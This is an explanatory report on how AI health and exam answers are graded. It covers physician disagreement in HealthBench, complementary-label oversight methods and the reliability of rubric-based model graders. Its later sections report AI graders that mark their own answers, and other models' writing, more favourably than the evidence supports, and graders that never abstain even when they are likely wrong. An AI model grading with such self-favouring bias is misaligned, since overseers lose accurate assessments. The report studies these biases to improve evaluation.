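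A newer or larger model can also fail the check. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse (2026)* reports 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, below the 0.65 it lists for the average physician.

Hisada and colleagues tested graders against a firmer reference, 997 verdicts for which physicians had resolved their disagreements. The best of nine grader configurations reached an F1 of 0.85 and the worst reached 0.80, compared with 0.76 between individual physicians. This comparison somewhat favors the models, because they were scored against the resolved verdicts, while the physicians were scored against each other. A more useful measure is the error on a single answer, which averaged 0.14 for the best grader on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large error when deciding whether one answer is safe to show a patient. Random errors of this size largely cancel out over 5,000 conversations, but the effect of a grader's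 general strictness does not.

### Where physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas used the same 60,896 verdicts to study why physicians disagree. At least one physician dissented in 22.5% of cases. If a few harsh graders or vague criteria caused these disagreements, OpenAI could retrain the graders or rewrite the criteria.

Borgohain and Mariathas first split up the variance in the verdicts. The physician who gave the verdict accounted for 2.4% of it, and the criterion being judged accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on neither. They call this the case-level residual and treat it as noise in professional judgment.

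That reading overstates the disagreement. Verdicts also vary because some answers meet a criterion and others do not, and physicians often agree on which. The variance of all verdicts is about 0.18, and the variance between two physicians judging the same case is half their disagreement rate, or about 0.11. So roughly 60% of the variance comes from physicians disagreeing about the same case, and about a fifth comes from differences that both physicians saw between answers.

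Their second analysis avoids this problem by trying to explain the disagreement directly. The criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of it. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. Criteria that call for a value judgment produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones, but wording and length together explained about 1% of the disagreement. A statistical model using such surface features could tell a disputed case from an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used the meaning of the full text did no better than guessing.

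Physicians also did not disagree any less when they graded within their own specialty. This is weak evidence, because the data did not include the physicians' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas inferred them from the cases each physician received.

Two things did help predict disagreement. The first was answer quality. Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over middling ones. This is partly circular because the analysis measured quality by the share of physicians who passed the answer, so a one-to-one split makes an answer middling by definition. When Borgohain and Mariathas left out the verdict they were trying to predict, the effect remained but explained only 3% of the variation.

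The second is missing information. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | – |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% | 2.55 |

One HealthBench user asks for "a final cause for my headache" and refuses to give any more information. One physician may want the answer to press for details, while another may accept a list of common causes and advice to see a doctor. When the medical evidence itself is unsettled, physicians can agree that a good answer should say so, which would explain why this kind of uncertainty made no difference to how much they agreed.

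Writing fuller conversations is a limited remedy for disagreement, since the type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in it. Conversations with missing context may also come with different criteria, such as whether the answer asked the right question, and these may be harder to judge however complete the conversation is. If test designers supplied all the missing details, HealthBench would also no longer test whether a model notices that something is missing, and real patients need models to notice this.

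### The limit on any grader

When two physicians disagree on a case, a grader can match at most one of them, regardless of its medical knowledge. In 1,000 cases with two physicians each, the physicians disagree on 225, so a grader can match no more than 1,775 of the 2,000 verdicts, or 89%.

The arithmetic only partly supports Borgohain and Mariathas's suggestion that GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 mostly reflects this limit and not a weakness of the model. A grader that was right in every case where the physicians agreed would have a macro F1 between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how it handled the split cases. By the same calculation, a typical physician scores 0.68, almost exactly what Agnoli and colleagues measured. GPT-4.1 is much closer to an ordinary physician than to the limit, and it must have contradicted physicians in some cases where they agreed with each other.

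The true limit is probably lower than 0.86, because two physicians sometimes agree by chance. Nobody knows how often, since no physician in the data graded the same case twice. In a pathology study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who reviewed the same borderline breast biopsies twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

The data also cannot show who was right when physicians disagreed. Exactly two physicians judged 94% of cases, so a split between them leaves no majority. Resolving disagreements, as Hisada and colleagues did, gives graders a clear target, which partly explains the higher F1 figures in their study. But the resolved verdict can hide that a competent physician rejected it.

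### Current scores

Physicians who answered HealthBench conversations without AI scored 0.13. When physicians could work from answers by OpenAI's April 2025 models, they scored 0.48, about the same as those models alone (0.49). A physician can score low without being wrong, because most criteria reward an answer for including something, and a busy physician may leave out much of what a rubric lists. The models' answers may still have been better than those physicians wrote without AI. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above those of other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI.

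Length also has a large effect on the comparison between models, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adjusts the scores for it. On the full benchmark, answers lose 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate.

| Model | Score before adjustment (%) | Average length (characters) | Adjusted score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
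| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, leads only after the adjustment. Without it, Astra scores below GPT-5.5 and well below the 67.2 that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in 2025. At OpenAI's rate, answers about 1,700 characters longer would close the gap with GPT-5, so shorter answers may explain most of the apparent decline since 2025.

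Astra's adjusted score is 36.6 on HealthBench Hard and 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus, where all five models in the system card score between 95 and 96. Comparisons with other companies' models are scarce. On the 79 conversations that Hisada and colleagues adapted for Japan, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.627, GPT-6.1 Sol 0.574 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.490. These scores came from a different grader and were not adjusted for length.

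OpenAI now believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, and recommends a newer test, HealthBench Professional, on which Astra scores 64.7. A ceiling near 58% is plausible for a test with contradictory criteria and disputed verdicts, but nobody has measured it, so some of the missing 42 points may still be for information that a patient needed.

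## Experts who can only say which answers are wrong

HealthBench relies on physicians who can each judge a whole conversation. When a question spans several specialties, there may be no single expert who knows the right answer. Suppose a patient has fatigue and swollen legs, and the possible answers are heart failure, kidney disease, an underactive thyroid and lymphoma. A cardiologist who has seen the heart scan can rule out heart failure but cannot choose among the other three.

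A complementary label is a verdict that a particular option is wrong. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use these labels to estimate how often a model is right without an answer key. Each option belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, they pick one specialist at random and ask whether the option in that person's field is correct. A "no" is a complementary label, while a "yes" gives the right answer, which they call an ordinary label.

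### From rejected options to accuracy

Say that a rejection "hits" the model when the specialist rejects the option the model chose. There are K options, of which one is right, and the model's accuracy is A. If the model chose the right option, a correct rejection never hits it. If the model chose a wrong option, the rejected option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones, so the chance of a hit is 1 ÷ (K − 1). Therefore:

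hit rate = (1 − A) ÷ (K − 1)

A = 1 − (K − 1) × hit rate

Yin and colleagues write this as A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where q is the share of rejected answers that differ from the model's answer. Substituting q = 1 − hit rate gives the formula above. The correction comes from *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (2018), an earlier paper on training classifiers with labels that identify a wrong answer.

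If experts reject one of four options on each of 1,000 questions, and the rejected option is the model's answer 100 times, the model's estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 70%. That implies about 300 wrong answers, of which the experts have identified only 100. The method can therefore estimate a model's overall accuracy, but it can't confirm that a particular answer is correct for a patient.

The estimate is also less precise than one from ordinary labels, because multiplying the hit rate by K − 1 multiplies its random error too:

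standard error with rejections = 3 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 2.8 points

standard error with ordinary labels = √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.4 points

To match n ordinary labels, an evaluator needs n × (1 + (K − 2) ÷ A) rejections, or about 3,860 in this example. With ten options and the same accuracy, the number rises to about 12,400. The paper also gives a bound on the error that holds at any sample size. In this example, the bound guarantees with 95% probability that the estimate is within about 11.5 points of the truth, roughly twice the usual margin of 5.6.

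### Adding the confirmed answers

Asking specialists at random also produces some ordinary labels. With four options, about one specialist in four says "yes", so 1,000 rejections come with about 333 confirmations. Yin and colleagues calculate an accuracy estimate from each group and average the two, giving more weight to the one with the smaller variance. A maximum-likelihood version gives almost the same results. In the example, the standard error is 2.5 points for the confirmations alone, 2.8 for the rejections alone and 1.9 for both together.

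The 333 confirmations receive 56% of the weight. Under the paper's formula, they receive at least half whenever there are K − 1 rejections for each confirmation, the ratio that random selection produces. The rejections can therefore cut the standard error by at most 29%, however many options there are. This gain is useful but modest for a method meant to work with few ordinary labels.

An evaluator can use the same specialists more efficiently by sending each question to the specialist for the option the model chose, if specialists can reliably accept or reject the option in their own field. The verdict shows whether the model was right, so 1,000 verdicts give the same 1.4-point error as ordinary labels. Labels from random selection do not depend on the model, however, so the evaluator can reuse them to score any number of models.

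### Tests with simulated specialists

No specialists took part in the experiments. Yin and colleagues generated every "yes" and "no" from existing answer keys, because collecting labels for tasks beyond human ability would have been too expensive. They tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and, for mathematics, GPT-4.1-nano. In the table, the first two columns of results use 300 labels each (120 for GPQA). The combined estimate adds K − 1 rejections for each ordinary label. The figures after ± are the average standard errors within a run.

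| Test (number of options) | Ordinary labels | Same number of rejections | Combined | Full answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions (10) | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 | 78.0 |
| MedQA, medical licensing questions (4) | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 | 92.7 |
| GPQA (4) | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 | 59.5 |
| MATH, competition problems (5) | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 7.7 | 44.9 ± 2.4 | 44.2 |

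The formula works as the derivation predicts, which is unsurprising because the simulated labels satisfy its assumptions exactly. Each rejection contributes much less than an ordinary label. On MMLU-Pro, 2,700 rejections reduced the error by about as much as 240 more ordinary labels would have.

Two further tests come closer to divided expertise. In one, the model sorted 3,269 Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, each of which would have its own analyst. Its estimated accuracy was 21.7 ± 2.9% from the ordinary labels alone and 22.6 ± 2.6% with the rejections added. Because accuracy was so low and there were so many options, about 3,000 rejections gave less information than 50 ordinary labels. In the other, the model sorted abstracts of medical papers into five disease categories. Its estimated accuracy was 70.4 ± 1.0% from ordinary labels alone and 69.7 ± 0.7% from both kinds of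 feedback combined. Neither test needs knowledge from several fields at once, because a general reader of financial reports or medical abstracts could probably do most of the sorting.

### Rejections as a training signal

Yin and colleagues also used rejections to improve AI systems without changing the underlying model. They took two existing programs, ADAS and AFlow, in which a model proposes workflows for answering questions. Each program scores the workflows on a small set of questions and uses the scores to guide the next proposals. The score is normally accuracy against an answer key, but Yin and colleagues calculated it from complementary labels. For medical abstracts, the best ADAS workflow listed the medical principles in the text and then classified it. The best AFlow workflow wrote a review, generated several answers and chose the most consistent one.

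The resulting workflows beat hand-designed ones, such as step-by-step reasoning and debate between models, on GPQA, MATH and the medical abstracts. ADAS reached 47.2%, 88.1% and 67.8% on the three tests, and AFlow reached 47.2%, 86.8% and 68.9%.

These results probably overstate performance somewhat, because the team ran each search with two scores and reported whichever worked better. The scores were the raw share of rejections that missed (q) and the accuracy calculated from it. The choice made a large difference for ADAS, which reached 47.2% on GPQA with q but 42.4% with the calculated accuracy. On the medical abstracts, it reached 61.6% with q and 67.8% with the calculated accuracy.

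Converting q to accuracy multiplies the variance by (K − 1)², which is how Yin and colleagues explain the gaps. But the conversion also multiplies the real differences between workflows by K − 1, so the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't change and the same workflow ranks first. The gaps may instead come from luck in the search, or from how the model that proposes workflows responds to scores that look different. If luck explains much of the gaps, reporting the better of two runs overstates how well the labels work.

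### Which option gets rejected

The formula requires the rejected option to be a random choice among the wrong ones. In the example, the model gives 300 wrong answers to 1,000 questions. Suppose 200 of them are the most plausible wrong option, 80 are the next and 20 are the least plausible. The model's true accuracy is 70%, but the estimate depends on which options the specialists reject:

| Option rejected | Expected hits | Estimated accuracy |
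|---|---|---|
| Any wrong option, at random | 100 | 70% |
| Always the least plausible | 20 | 94% |
| Always the most plausible | 200 | 40% |
| At random, but never the most plausible | 50 | 85% |

When people can choose which wrong answer to reject, they do not choose at random. In *CLImage* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers saw an image with four randomly drawn labels and picked any one that was wrong. They picked some labels, such as "airplane" and "automobile", more often than others, and they tended to reject animal labels for images of vehicles. Specialists who did the same would reject options that a model rarely chooses, which would make the model's accuracy look too high.

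Yin and colleagues address this problem by selecting the specialist at random, which works as long as every specialist gives a verdict. But a careful cardiologist will sometimes say "I can't rule it out", most often when heart disease is a plausible explanation. If the evaluator discards these replies, the usable answers are no longer a random sample, and the remaining rejections lean towards implausible options, as in the last row of the table.

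Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026), in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, call the uniform assumption too strong for realistic labelling. Their alternative for training classifiers allows some options to be rejected more often than others. It still assumes that the chance of rejecting a given wrong option is the same for every question, so it would not correct for specialists who abstain on hard cases.

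Choosing the rejected labels uniformly at random can also make training worse. Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with 100 possible labels in *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*. Accuracy was about 6% when the rejected labels were chosen uniformly, and 46% when they grouped similar images and drew the rejected labels for each group from only four labels. A method that uses such a pattern has to know it or estimate it, usually from two to five correctly labelled examples per class.

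### Specialists who are wrong

The formula also assumes that specialists never reject the right option. In the *CLImage* datasets, between 2.8% and 5.2% of rejections were wrong. If 4% were wrong in the four-option example, the estimate would fall from 70% to about 63%. A perfect model would score 88% with four options and 64% with ten. Collecting more labels does not reduce this error, and it is largest for the most accurate models, which the method is meant to oversee.

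Crowdworkers are not specialists, but they were labelling everyday objects, so a 4% error rate may be optimistic for difficult medical questions, given that HealthBench's physicians disagreed about a single criterion in 22.5% of cases. Wrong rejections also damage training. With one standard method, a ten-class image classifier reached 64% accuracy when trained on simulated rejections and 35% when trained on the crowdworkers' rejections. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to labelling errors.

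Yin and colleagues argue that their design leaves less room for bias because each specialist makes only a yes-or-no check in their own field. The design does avoid one known weakness of specialists, who are less efficient diagnosticians than generalists when working outside their field, according to *The gaps in specialists’ diagnoses*, an article in an Australian medical journal.

However, specialists are biased towards seeing problems as part of their own field. In *Medical errors as a result of specialization* (2003), 32 physicians from four subspecialties of internal medicine each worked through four cases. They tended to "pull" cases towards their own specialty and gave diagnoses within it higher probabilities. A cardiologist with this bias would say "yes" too often, so some confirmations, which are more informative than rejections, would be wrong.

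Suppose specialists wrongly claimed 10% of the cases that belonged to someone else. About 433 of 1,333 questions would then have a confirmed answer, and 100 of those answers would be false. A model with 70% accuracy would score only 56% on the confirmed questions if its mistakes were unrelated to the specialists' mistakes. If the model tended to give the same false answers as the specialists, its score could instead be too high.

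### Questions without a list of options

Most questions patients ask do not come with a list of options, so K is undefined and a hit rate cannot be converted into accuracy. A specialist could still reject part of a free-text answer, much as a negative criterion in a rubric penalises a fault, but this would give only a count of the errors found.

An evaluator could turn an open question into a multiple-choice one by listing candidate diagnoses, but the list may omit the correct diagnosis. Every specialist would then correctly say "no". With four options, a quarter of these rejections would apply to the model's answer, so the formula would put the model's accuracy at 25% on questions it could not have got right.

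More than one option can also be right. The patient with swollen legs may have both heart failure and kidney disease, in which case two specialists would correctly say "yes". Specialists are also likely to reject correct answers in cases like this. In *Sensitivity for multimorbidity*, general practitioners and psychiatrists who watched eight video case studies underdiagnosed 71% of the cases involving more than one illness. Yin and colleagues accept that when the boundary of the right answer is unclear, neither kind of label is reliable and accuracy needs a new definition.

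## What a rubric does for an automated grader

HealthBench's model grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. That agreement could come from the model's own medical knowledge or from the rubric it applied. If it comes from the rubric, a much cheaper model could do the grading.

### Exam questions with an official answer

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tried to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the grader's intelligence, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams in subjects from chemistry to civics. A strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, extracted each question from the published exam papers, along with the official answer and marking criteria where the exam board had released them. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then answered the questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort,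 a setting that controls how long a model works on a task. Each of these six combinations of model and effort graded every answer three times, as well as an empty answer sheet and a sheet of official answers, for a total of 3,456 grades.

The answer being graded accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, and the grader for 0.2%. Luna's average score rose from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks when it wrote answers at higher effort, while raising a grader's effort changed the scores it gave by at most 0.006. The cheap graders gave almost the same scores as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the strongest models from the same two companies.

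The 95.6% somewhat overstates how well the graders agree on the quality of answers. The analysis divides the variance among answers, graders and combinations of the two, so differences in question difficulty count towards the answers' share. Graders who agreed only on which questions were hard would also produce a high figure. The comparison of effort levels is better evidence, because it holds the questions and answers fixed.

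Lin tested which part of the rubric mattered by removing it in two steps for 12 of the questions and having the six graders mark the same answers again.

| What the graders saw | Reliability (ICC) | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer and marking criteria | 0.880 | – |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 |

Removing the criteria had no measurable effect on reliability. When Lin also removed the official answer, reliability fell from 0.888 to 0.628, scores rose, and the graders' reasoning effort started to matter. A grader without the answer has to solve the problem itself, so how well it grades depends on its ability to do so.

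Results on five questions support the explanation that the official answer supplies the expertise, though five is a small sample. The full rubric had clearly separated good answers from bad ones on all five. Without the official answer, the separation was just as large on a mathematics question and a civics question, because a grader could work out the answer for itself. It fell to about a third of its original size on questions that a grader could check only against the official answer.

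The result therefore doesn't extend to questions without an official answer, which include most of what patients and clients ask. Criteria may still be useful for those questions. An exam criterion may just divide up the points for an answer printed next to it, but a HealthBench criterion such as "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" contains part of the answer, so removing it would be more like removing Lin's official answer.

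Lin's essay questions could have tested criteria on their own, but they didn't produce a usable result. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer, so the criteria were the only guidance. The graders scored the six models' essays within 0.04 of one another both with and without a detailed rubric. No human marked any of the answers, so the study cannot show whether the essays were equally good or the graders could not tell them apart.

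### When a low reliability figure misleads

Six other questions came from exams that published no marking criteria, and most of these also had no official answer. Reliability on these six was only 0.466, compared with more than 0.94 elsewhere, although the graders did not disagree more. The highest and lowest scores for the same answer were 0.080 apart on average, compared with 0.085 and 0.092 for the questions with the most detailed rubrics.

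The ICC fell because the graders gave every answer nearly the same score. Suppose the scores for any one answer vary between graders with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the answers' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.23, roughly what Lin found with detailed rubrics, the ICC is:

0.23² ÷ (0.23² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.95

With a standard deviation of 0.043, which Lin found without criteria, the same graders get:

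0.043² ÷ (0.043² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.43

An ICC depends on the set of answers as well as on the graders, so adding a few terrible answers to a test will raise the ICC.

### One rubric against more elaborate methods

If an automated grader's performance depends mostly on its rubric, a better-engineered rubric might improve the grading. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested this at RAND, a US policy research organisation. They compared five ways of grading on four sets of answers that experts had already scored: school essays, models' responses to harmful requests, answers about laboratory biology, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier.

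The simplest method gives the model the experts' rubric and one answer, and asks for a score. The other four add steps. One has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail. Another checks one criterion at a time, as HealthBench does, and adds up the results. A third has a model split the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, then fits their weights automatically. The last uses DSPy, a program that searches for a better-worded prompt. The table gives each method's average distance from the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

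| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| One criterion at a time | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Rubric split into weighted parts | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Prompt tuned by DSPy | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The single rubric was the best or close to the best everywhere. Dev and colleagues suspect that DSPy overfitted. It tuned the prompt on answers that one model wrote and another scored, with an expert correcting the scores they found wrong. A prompt tuned this way may fit the models' standards for a good answer better than the experts'.

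Some of the worst results seem to come from broken prompts rather than poor judgment by the graders. With the rewritten rubric, four of the five grader models had an error of 43.6% or 43.7% on harmful requests. With the DSPy prompt, four had an error of 18.8% on DNA orders. Different models rarely have such similar error rates, so these prompts may have led them to give nearly every answer the same score. The results are a reason to be careful with automated prompt-writing, but they don't show that detailed rubrics are harmful in general.

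Checking one criterion at a time helped weaker graders on the biology answers, where rubrics had up to 22 items. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, while GPT-4.1's rose slightly. A small model may lose track of a long list of criteria that a larger one can handle all at once.

RAND's main result is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but the baseline graders used that rubric too. They were weaker or older models, so the reduction measures the effect of a better model rather than a better method. On harmful requests, an older model trained specifically for grading had an error of 34.6% with this rubric, compared with 9.8% for GPT-4.1. This limits Lin's claim that grading needs no intelligence. A stronger grader adds little above some level of ability, but Lin did not test how low that level is, and RAND's baseline graders were evidently below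 it.

Dev and colleagues also ran a small pilot with non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded the 48 biology answers, all using the experts' rubrics. GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on essays. On biology it was 1.5 points lower, which was not statistically significant after allowing for differences between individual graders. The model cost less than a thousandth as much. Three people per subject are too few to say how non-experts compare with models in general, but at that cost the model would be the sensible choice even if it were only as accurate as they are.

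### Expert standards for news sources

Rating the sources in a news summary is a better test of what expert criteria add, because there is no official answer for how good those sources are. Goldfarb and colleagues had an expert panel define six types of source, such as scholarly, journalistic and commercial, and a separate label for state-controlled outlets. The panel's formula turns these labels into a score from 0 to 100 for the whole answer. Two experts who had not helped write the standards agreed well on the type of source (alpha 0.83) and moderately on state control (0.69).

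The team then compared its automated grader with two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each agent received a short task description and some unlabeled examples, wrote its own rubric and revised it once. The expert-guided grader also ran on Claude Code.

| Agreement with the experts | With expert standards | Claude Code's own rubric | Codex's own rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
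| Identifying bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking of whole answers (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in the answer's score (0–100) | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The gap is large, but part of it comes from the way the team set up the test. The experts defined all commercial and informal sources as "bad", so an agent that accepted a carefully researched commercial page would agree with them less often without necessarily being wrong. The expert-guided grader had also been repeatedly adjusted against labelled examples that the agents were not given. The comparison therefore shows that capable models do not match this panel's standards unaided, but it does not separate the value of the written standards from that of the labelled examples.

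Even with expert standards, the correlation was only 0.37 for whole-answer scores, which a comparison of models would rely on. Goldfarb and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the result. They all list an affiliation with Forum AI, an evaluation company, and a finding that strong models cannot grade well without expert standards is a reason to buy its service.

### Why a consistent grader can be biased

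Agreement among graders measures reliability, which is whether a different grader or a second grading would give a similar score. Validity is whether the score reflects the quality people care about. A grader that scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly, but one that gives extra points for fluency can change the ranking.

The score that a grader gives an answer can be written as:

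score = true quality + shared bias + random error

The shared bias is whatever all the graders wrongly reward or penalise, such as a polished style. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) counts only disagreement between graders as error. If every grader gives polished answers the same undeserved bonus, the ICC therefore counts that bonus as a real difference between answers.

Suppose experts wrote half of a large set of texts and a model wrote the other half, with the same average quality. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and each grader's random error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If every grader adds 2 points to the model's texts, that bonus has a variance of 1 across the whole set, so the variance between texts doubles.

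| | Reliability (ICC) | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2-point bonus for model-written texts | 2 ÷ 2.25 = 0.89 | 0.67 |

The bias makes the graders look more reliable while their scores become less accurate.

Using more graders does not help. If an expert's text is worth 8 points and a model's text is worth 7, the bonus raises the model's average score to 9, and a single grader ranks the model's text higher 92% of the time. Averaging the scores of nine graders cancels most of their random errors but not the bonus, so the model's text ranks higher more than 99.99% of the time.

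Lin added two answer sheets to check validity, one empty and one containing the official answers. The empty sheet scored zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers averaged 0.990 of full marks. These results rule out gross errors, such as giving everybody a good mark, but they might not reveal a bonus for fluent writing, because an empty page has no style to reward and the official answers are already close to the maximum.

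Lin also checked whether the two models favoured longer answers or their own, and found neither of these common biases. Longer answers to the same question scored higher, with a correlation of 0.60 to 0.74. However, Sonnet's answers were on average 2.3 times as long as Luna's and scored about the same, so the graders were probably rewarding completeness rather than length. These findings apply to graders with an official answer to check against, which leaves less room for style to matter.

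### Padding and reversed answers

Another way to test validity is to damage an answer and see whether its score falls. *RubricRobustness* (ICML 2026) did this with two widely used rubric-based grading systems, one for medical questions and one for general questions. The researchers took answers the systems had already graded and reversed the meaning of statements, deleted parts, or added irrelevant text. The graders reliably caught the reversals but often failed to penalise the padding.

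The way rubrics add up points may explain the difference. Under the invented emphysema rubric, an answer loses 5 points if it reverses the statement that surgery will not fix the problem, but none if it adds five paragraphs on the history of surgery. The grader has applied the rubric correctly in both cases, so a more capable grader would give the same scores.

A designer could add a criterion that penalises irrelevant material, or adjust scores for length as OpenAI does with HealthBench. The criterion seems better because a length adjustment also penalises a long answer that the patient needs in full.

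### Graders that mark their own answers

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, tested nine model graders against ten physicians. Five small models each completed 3,800 sentences from German medical flashcards, like "The hormone that lowers blood sugar is ___". Physicians and model graders then marked each of the 19,000 answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained. Both groups saw the flashcard's answer for guidance.

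On the 200 questions all ten physicians graded, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with their majority verdict at a kappa of 0.694. A typical physician agreed with the majority of the other nine at 0.709. The weakest model, Gemma 3 4B, reached only 0.327 with the same instructions and reference answers, which is further evidence that applying a rubric takes some ability.

Five of the nine graders had also written answers. To look for self-preference, Philipp and colleagues compared each one's verdicts on its own answers with unrelated models' verdicts on the same answers. Four of the five marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than the unrelated models did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, did so 4 points less often. Graders also favoured other models from their own family in five of six comparisons, by 4 to 12 points.

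These figures may overstate self-preference because they don't subtract a grader's general leniency. A model that passed 10 percentage points more of everybody's answers than its peers would appear to favour itself by 10 points. Lin's comparison avoids this problem because it shows how each model graded both its own and the other's answers. A grader may also pass its own wrong answer because it still doesn't know the right one and mistakes its own term for a synonym.

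The cause of the bias hardly matters to anyone comparing models. Judged by physicians, the two best models in the study were 66.0% and 56.6% accurate. If one of them had graded both, a bias of 8 to 16 points could have erased or greatly widened that gap. Using a grader from an unrelated model family is an easy precaution, but it doesn't remove biases that all models share.

Averaging several graders barely helped. The best panel of five models reached a kappa of 0.695, against 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though the researchers chose the panel after seeing the results. The weaker models may have lowered the panel's score, or the models may have made many of the same mistakes.

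### Graders that never abstain

The physicians could abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine model graders abstained on at most about 0.5% of answers overall. Among these seven, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, which agreed best with the physicians, never abstained in 19,000 verdicts.

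Gemini 3 Flash contradicted the physicians' majority on about one answer in eight, and its verdicts gave no sign of which ones, which makes it hard to decide which cases to send to an expert. Abstaining more often would help only if the grader abstained on the answers it was likely to misjudge. Qwen3-4B abstained on 4.2% of answers, but slightly less often on the hardest questions than on the easiest, so its abstentions would be a poor guide to which answers physicians should review.

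### Model-written text against expert originals

Researchers at Meta found signs that model graders favor model-written text, a bias that an unrelated grader might not fix. They took published computer-science papers, removed a section such as the introduction or conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of roughly the same length. Model graders then chose between the original and the replacement, seeing them in both orders. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news article on the work, the graders chose the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and graded. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and grader.

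A grader that chooses the model's version may be right. Physicians have rated some model answers above those of other physicians, and a published introduction can be badly written. The result shows a bias only if the originals were usually better. Meta's team assumed they were, which is reasonable because experts wrote them about their own research, but it is hard to verify for any one section.

A standard rubric strengthened the grader's preference for the model's section over the expert's. When GPT-5.6 wrote grading criteria for each task, the model's section scored higher every time, though it is hard to believe that no expert had written the better one. Meta's researchers found that these early rubrics tended to penalise deliberate omissions and reward breadth and surface fluency. An introduction that tries to cover the whole paper meets more criteria, even if a reader would find it worse.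 The rubric probably also made the grading more consistent, which would turn a frequent preference into a unanimous one, much as averaging the scores of nine biased graders would.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, proposes improving how AI research agents write by training them with rubrics derived from expert writing. The researchers collect expert passages, generate model versions, and revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the expert passages score higher than the model versions. Novaknown reports that in an early test on papers held back from the revisions, the expert passages' average score went from 4.2 below the model versions' to 2.76 above it over seven rounds.

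That test used only five held-back papers, and the revisions aimed directly at making the expert text score higher. A rubric can do that by rewarding good writing, or by rewarding signs of human authorship that have nothing to do with quality. Either could produce the score gap, so the method needs people to check the results.

Meta reported 38 human judgments. In 18 of them, the researchers compared versions of sections from their own papers without knowing which model had written each one, and 16 times they preferred the model trained with the new rubrics to the same model before training. For short stories, readers preferred the trained model 19 times out of 20. These margins are clear for such small tests and suggest that the rubrics reward something readers value. But all 38 compared two versions of a model, so none tested whether the expert originals were better than the model's replacements.

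The method also worked much less well on Wikipedia articles. On a scale where human writing scored 10, training raised the model's score from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9 without this training. Meta partly blames the grading model used in training, which suggests that a rubric derived from experts still needs a capable grader.

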